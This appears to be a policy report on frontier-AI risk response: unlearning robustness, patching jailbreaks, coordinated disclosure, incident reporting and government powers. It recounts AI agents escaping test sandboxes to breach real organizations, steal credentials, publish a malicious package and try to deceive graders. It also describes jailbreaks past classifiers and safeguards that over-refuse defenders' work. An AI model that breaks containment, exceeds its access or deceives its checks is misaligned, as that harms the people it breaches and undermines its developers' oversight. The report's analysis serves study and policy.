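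In most tests, further training restores some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied common unlearning methods to a small Llama model until it got every question on the chosen material wrong. After further training on a small part of that material, the model could again answer many questions about the rest. In most cases, even training on harmless material brought some of the knowledge back. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods pushed accuracy below 40% (guessing would give 35%), but one round of training on similar material raised it above 45%, and five rounds raised it to about 50%.

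The 2026 results are not much better. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood an attacker who trained the model further. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Lucki and colleagues in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. They concluded that removing knowledge is about as fragile as training a model to refuse, because both mainly obscure the knowledge.

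A reasonable objection to these tests is that retraining a model on dangerous material may teach it the subject again rather than uncover what it still knew. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this argument, and adds that retraining works best when the tester knows which method and data the developer used. The objection is weaker for tests on facts left out of the retraining, such as those in *Erase or Hide?*, and hardly applies to the experiment with ten unrelated examples.

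A few newer unlearning methods appear to withstand retraining better. The one proposed in *Reliable Unlearning* kept accuracy below 40% after five rounds of retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most methods alter only the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Its own method also alters weaker patterns, and most of those changes survived retraining. In both cases the inventors tested their own method, so the results need confirmation from people trying to break it.

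Removing a dangerous capability can still be useful even if fine-tuning can restore it, as long as the developer keeps the weights. When a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service, the developer can apply the removal again afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that this took little compute and still reduced the model's score on hazardous biology, even after the model had been trained directly on that material. Reapplying the removal doesn't help once someone else has the weights, so removal can't yet replace good security or justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

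Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it and an attacker has to supply it. But this helps only with the next model, and someone has to decide in advance what to leave out. Anthropic describes its filtering of Fable 5's training data only in general terms.

Filtering also can't easily prevent skills that come from general ability. Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but when tested, the model did this better than specialized protein models. Mythos Preview's hacking skill likewise came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer could probably filter out the instructions for a particular pathogen, but it could hardly filter out hacking without also making the model worse at programming.

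### Checking a patch

To verify a patch, engineers repeat the request that revealed the problem, then try variations on it and other dangerous tasks, because a patch may block one wording and miss another. They also need to know that the model could do the task without the patch. Anthropic chose test tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

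The engineers also have to measure how the patch affects harmless work. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025 and recorded what it would have refused. Outside testers then look for weaknesses the company missed.

Anthropic had to verify a patch under pressure in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Their report led to the government order of June 12. By June 30 Anthropic had a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The engineering took at most the 18 days between the order and June 30, and may have taken less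 because Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. Someone could still find another technique, because the filter only reroutes the request and Fable 5 can still identify the same flaws, as Tom's Hardware points out. The patch also made the product worse, because the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

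The patch probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but outsiders can easily check its comparison with other models.

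Some workarounds deserve a stronger response than others. In July Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A workaround scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that other tools don't, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to what attackers already have, it scores zero regardless of the other criteria. For example, a workaround that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down its own problems.

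Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe workarounds as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, including a program for outside researchers to submit workarounds.

### Defenders refused

A safeguard that works can still do harm if it stops people from defending their systems. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to allow routine defensive work such as debugging, installing software fixes and investigating a break-in. They are also meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and searching for flaws in return for rewards. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do both as part of their daily work. Better classifiers can reduce mistaken blocks on clearly harmless requests, but allowing penetration testing and paid searches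 for flaws requires checks on the user, such as the trusted access programs.

The safety margin also blocked much of the low-risk work in between, such as looking for flaws that other models could already find. Anthropic changed this in September with Fable 5.1, which lets anyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks writing exploits. The company reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Part of that drop comes from the new rule, which allows some requests that Fable 5 would have blocked. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, so it will still refuse some defenders' harmless work.

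## Telling others what was found

Software makers, competitors with similar models and anyone whose systems a model has already entered all need information from the developer, but some of it would be just as useful to an attacker. To repair a flaw, a maintainer has to know where it is and how to trigger it, which is also what an attacker would start from. Developers therefore usually tell the people who can repair something first, and the general public last and in the least detail.

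### Software makers

Security researchers use the term "coordinated disclosure" for telling those who can fix or prepare for a danger before telling the public. The finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it, and holds back publication for a fixed period. According to Anthropic, this period is conventionally 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who might otherwise ignore the report. The delay after a patch gives users time to install it, which they need because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

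Project Glasswing has tested this procedure with far more flaws than it normally handles. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded the dashboard's figures in May.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
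| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Most candidate flaws never reach a maintainer. First, one of the six outside security firms that review them has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and found 94% of those valid. Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report. To get around this limit, it has sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything it had.

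Repairs have fallen even further behind. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, so more than six reports arrived for every patch. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports came in. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But volunteers maintain many of these projects, and several asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

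Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: many reports were less than 90 days old, its count probably missed patches that maintainers had not announced, and maintainers were already overloaded. The November figures make the first reason less convincing. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those reported flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably not real flaws, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them.

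Critics have been harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 1,654 marked as duplicates. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, almost three times as many, possibly because the ledger is out of date. VulnCheck, which works in the same business, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the findings matter little, but successful private reporting would also have kept the number low.

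Sending unchecked reports moves the review work onto maintainers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. That is more than half of those he examined, compared with about 6% of the findings that Anthropic's outside firms reviewed. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so most maintainers would probably see a lower share of false reports.

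Companies that repair their own code are much faster. They have paid staff and don't need to report flaws to anyone else. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for scanning code, used a weaker model than Mythos Preview and patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Infrastructure companies may be an exception. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that many such companies find patching very difficult, and that it remains unclear how much organizations with few resources will benefit.

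A developer can do a good deal of harm by reporting flaws carelessly. It can help somewhat by checking flaws more thoroughly, reporting fewer of them and starting with the most severe. It can also let others share the findings. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Anthropic decided in the spring to let Glasswing's partners share what they found with regulators and open-source maintainers.

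### From flaws to capabilities

One maintainer can usually fix a software flaw with a patch. But a dangerous capability may exist in several companies' models and threaten the people who run power grids, hospitals or DNA-synthesis firms, so the person who discovers it often doesn't know whom to warn. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a third party to the usual two, the finder and the maintainer.

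In their scheme, the finder may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, which collects the reports, decides which are serious and passes those on to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, such as the agency responsible for the threatened sector, AI companies, or firms that screen orders for dangerous DNA. This happens before the public hears about the capability, to give defenders as much time as possible.

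In their cybersecurity example, a developer evaluates its new model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use. Over the following months, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws across several infrastructure sectors so that their owners can patch them. Policymakers also require AI developers to protect their models better against theft. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks on US infrastructure achieve very little.

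The early steps are realistic, and Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview without a coordinator. The ending assumes that defenders have a full year and that owners patch most of the important flaws in that time. Both assumptions now look optimistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched one of Mythos Preview's best results within weeks, and seven months into Glasswing, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. A coordinator would help a warning reach the right people sooner but would not give them more engineers to fix the flaws.

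O'Brien and colleagues also asked why someone who finds a dangerous capability might not report it. Companies feared that agencies would leak their trade secrets. A tester who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might break the law just by receiving them. If a hired evaluator and the developer disagreed about how serious a finding was, nobody could settle the dispute. Independent researchers had no obvious office to report to. A researcher without a trusted contact may publish the finding instead, which tells attackers about the capability at the same time as everyone else.

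### Other developers

Competitors need to know which capability to look for and how the developer got its model to show it, so they can run the same test on their own models. The best time to tell them is after confirming the finding and before publishing it. This carries some risk, because a careless competitor learns that the capability is within reach, and the method for testing it may also work well for using it.

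Companies shared few such results in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues attributed this to fear of leaks and to uncertainty about antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement that tried to solve both problems. Its member companies, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum, and the members have said little in public about what they exchange.

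The events of July 2026 suggest that private sharing had little effect. Anthropic started searching its own records after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. OpenAI had identified its models as the attackers only the day before, so it could not have warned others about that attack much earlier. But it had known since July 5 that agents in its tests had compromised an internal service. If it had told other developers then, they might have checked their own test environments two weeks earlier.

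OpenAI's public disclosure worked well as a warning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic found three incidents of its own within three days, and Meta reported a breakout soon afterwards. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that other companies' silence did not mean they had nothing to report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* urged other developers to search their records too.

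### Government agencies

An agency needs to know what the model can do, how strong the evidence is, who has access and how well the company protects the weights. It should learn this early enough to order tests of competitors' models. But a government file on unpatched flaws or weapons-related abilities would attract spies, and the government may be tempted to use the capability itself.

Developers can voluntarily tell agencies what they found at any time. The rules below set deadlines by which they must report. In the European Union, the deadlines are ones that companies promised to meet when they signed a voluntary code.

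| Rule | In effect | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours for a critical safety incident | State government |
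| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

Developers and members of the public can submit reports to California through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but neither process requires a company to tell the public.

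California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that takes months to notice an incident has not missed it. The deadline also applies only to events the law defines as critical safety incidents, and the state said the Hugging Face intrusion fell short of the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under the statute's definition, stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion.

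The law's remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. An official could have asked whether the agents' attempts to deceive automated graders qualified, but it would still have been hard to show that those attempts materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

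Other reporting laws would not reliably fill the gap. KQED notes that California requires companies to reveal when hackers have taken people's data. That duty falls on the hacked company, which can't report a breach it has not noticed. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and looks broad enough to cover a model that attacks another company, but it is less clear whether it covers a research model that the developer never intended to sell.

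On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. The Next Web points out that OpenAI opposed an earlier version of the law and supported this one only after the governor signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI did. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, mocked some of OpenAI's wording but welcomed the request, because lawmakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

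The proposal addresses the gap because it depends on what the model did rather than how many people it hurt. It came in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to pass it. By then OpenAI had also learned that its agents had entered Australian government systems, but it did not tell Australia for another 20 days.

### Customers, victims and the public

Customers mostly need instructions and usually don't need to know how an attack works. Users of flawed software should hear that an update is urgent once it is ready, and a developer's own customers should hear at once if their data is exposed or their service is about to change. Even a bare announcement of a patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw, so Anthropic advises software makers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to keep pressing users who have not installed them.

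An organization that a model has broken into needs to know immediately which systems the model entered, when, and which passwords or keys it took. These details could help a second attacker, so the developer should send them privately to someone who can act on them. In the 2026 incidents, how soon victims heard depended largely on the developer.

| Incident | Access began | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
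|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organizations | April at the earliest | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth organization | January | August | By September 9 | September 9, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | September 23, by Australia's prime minister |

Anthropic's first three incidents happened during hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes how one model found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry.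 The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last case, a model broke into an online application but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations on July 23, found all three incidents the next day, and began contacting the victims on July 27. Two of the victims had not noticed anything and might never have found out without Anthropic's message. The company had still not reached the third when it published its account on July 30.

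Anthropic had also missed an incident. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, to disclose quickly, it had used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but had left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across those transcripts and found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

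The July disclosure was therefore prompt but incomplete. That seems better than delaying it, since three organizations would otherwise have waited weeks longer for Anthropic to finish a search that did not concern them. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. It had been running models with open internet access since at least January, but began looking only after another company had been embarrassed.

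OpenAI found the Australian incidents in a similar review of its past tests. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the most serious one began with a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Agents also obtained information they may not have been entitled to from a state crime-statistics office and a state health department. They tried and failed to bypass access controls at a fourth agency.

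OpenAI waited about four weeks after the discovery to inform Services Australia. It wanted time to investigate so that it could give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. That reason has some merit, since in some cases it was unclear whether the agents had done anything a member of the public could not do, and a premature alarm could have caused needless worry about medical records. But the agency could have replaced the stolen credentials without knowing why the model took them. It needed only the date, the system and the list of credentials to do so, and OpenAI could have sent those first and the explanation later.

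OpenAI also addressed the message badly, sending it to a general government inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A developer can't prepare a contact at every organization its models might break into, but national cybersecurity agencies are an obvious place to start. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers build working relationships with government defenders before they need them.

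If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied to the breach and to Australia, OpenAI would have missed it. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". That fits what Anthropic did in July. But by then OpenAI had taken most of the bad publicity for admitting that its models had escaped, which made it easier for Anthropic to be open.

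The public needs to know roughly what a model can do or has done, whom it affected and what the company has changed. Publishing that much rarely helps attackers if the flaws have been fixed, and it lets outsiders judge the company's response. If the company waits too long, someone else may break the news. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breaches on September 23, and OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days later.

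At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had already done this the week before, when it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports. Kwon also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting. In November, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

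## What governments can do

In most cases so far, companies decided what to restrict and when to inform the authorities. Governments can make some of those decisions instead. The table lists the powers a government could have, in order of force, and shows which governments have each one today.

| Power | Who has it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Advise developers | Any government | Nothing |
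| Test a model before release | United States, United Kingdom | The developer agrees |
| Demand information | European Union | The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request with a legal basis and a deadline |
| Require protections | European Union; China; California, for protections the company has promised | EU: an evaluation raises serious concern. China: the provider wants to offer its model to the public. California: the company publishes a safety framework |
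| Block or withdraw a model | European Union; China, before release; United States, through export controls | EU: the Commission judges it necessary and appropriate. China: the model fails its assessment. US: the Commerce Department sends the company a letter |
| Fine the developer | European Union; California | EU: the company sees the preliminary findings and can reply. California: the attorney general sues |

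### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow classified tests, which a company can't run alone. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major US labs, although Meta is not among them.

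The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. Its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 provide some of the best outside evidence on either model, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

A government that tests a model before launch can still be surprised by what others find later. By Anthropic's account, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government had the model withdrawn because of a narrower jailbreak that other researchers had found.

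On June 2, ten days before that withdrawal, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order to expand voluntary testing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may let officials help choose those partners. The testing provisions expressly do not authorize compulsory licensing.

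The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss developers that decline to take part, models that fall outside narrow criteria, and risks that take longer than 30 days to find. The scheme would also miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The Trump administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they promised internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but officials have no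 way to enforce them.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets its AI Office test a model if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating an EU-wide risk. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

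Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, refusing access to the model or giving misleading answers, so it is riskier for a company to mislead the Commission than to publish a misleading blog post.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in 12 days before these powers began. The Commission's response has since gone as follows.

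| Date | Step | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses its models' role | 0 |
| August 2 | The Commission's powers begin | 12 |
| October 9 | The Commission's scientific panel meets | 80 |
| By mid-October | The Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | About 86 |
| November 24 | The Commission has both companies' replies | 126 |
| December 4 | The press reports that formal proceedings are planned | 136 |
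| December or January 2027 | Proceedings expected to open | Up to 194 |

Only the first 12 days of the delay were due to the law. Another 68 days passed before Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the experts (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open in December or slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

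The Commission could hardly have limited the damage even if it had started on August 2, because OpenAI had already locked the weights and stopped training the model mainly responsible. The Commission can still establish facts. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which European companies they affected, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since.

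The companies could answer that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible for the attack. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agrees that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under that reading, developers would not find out that they had legal duties until their containment had failed.

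Another option, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. This has a firmer basis in the law, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of developing the most powerful general-purpose models. It is unclear whether that duty covers a model the company never intends to release, and the question may well end up in court.

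### What officials need to know

State agencies in the US can't ask for nearly as much information. California, New York and Illinois require incident reports to include little more than a date and a short summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to judge an event like the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and how long it took to detect and stop the attack.

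OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August report, but it did so by choice. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet, which discourages candor. They want agencies to have the investigative powers to ask follow-up questions. To avoid delaying the emergency response, a company could send a brief notice first and the full report once it has dealt with the danger.

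The information also has to reach someone who can act on it. Some state laws limit what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of internal use, even though the federal government would lead the response to a national security emergency. The EU is better placed to share information, because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission give confidential material to other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

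### Compulsory protections in California and China

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would barely affect a frontier developer's finances, although a public lawsuit might. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic has done several times, so the law constrains it most between revisions.

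*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, defends the general approach of having companies design the protections, since they have most of the technical expertise, and having officials check them. This works only if the state is able to check them, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

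SB 53 doesn't let anyone order a developer to stop a model. According to Varona (2026), California published recommendations for further legislation on November 18, 2026, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations before officials could use any new powers.

Since 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The assessment is mainly about content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and much less about weapons or hacking, though that may be changing. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and judged two of them high-risk, partly out of concern that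 people without training could use such models to produce complete attack code.

China can also build on an existing emergency plan. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI that defines ten types of incident and four levels of severity. The guide divides a response into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

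*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes making safety frameworks compulsory as part of this system. Writing a framework in advance would cover much of the first phase, and running its tests at set intervals would provide early warning. The proposal would help less in the third phase, when somebody has to stop a model that is already doing harm.

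### How Washington withdrew a model

The US government has gone further than any of these, without a law specific to AI. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export license. The department regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department did not publish the letter or its reasons.

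Anthropic disabled both models the same day. A government can therefore have a model withdrawn about as fast as a developer can withdraw one by choice, but it needs the developer to carry out the order. This sort of letter controls who may use a model, so it would have been much less useful against the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have kept running the same test with American staff.

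The order's legal basis is doubtful. The letter cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is meant to keep products away from the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

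Letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users receive answers to their questions but never receive the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not yet have that power.

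The government's best reply is probably that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because users could copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can reconstruct the code from the program with a lot of effort.

US emergency powers look like an even weaker basis for restricting foreign access to a model. The government already restricts some cloud services for Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many US sanctions. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. An existing emergency order on communications technology was designed to control imports rather than exports.

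An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the directive was lawful, and the legal basis for another such letter would be just as uncertain.

On June 26 the government let about 100 US organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

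In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying the controls resulted from how it had responded to the problem. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former senior Pentagon official, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts or standard procedure. Just Security notes in the government's defense that, without broader AI regulation, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private letters to one company at a time.

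The US government can also get developers to cooperate by asking, as it did with the limited release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight.

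Governments can also influence developers through purchasing, and could use contracts to reward those with good safeguards. In 2026, the US government instead used its purchasing to punish a developer for keeping a restriction. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk early that year after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and Trump and his defense secretary outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports.

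### What Congress might let an official stop

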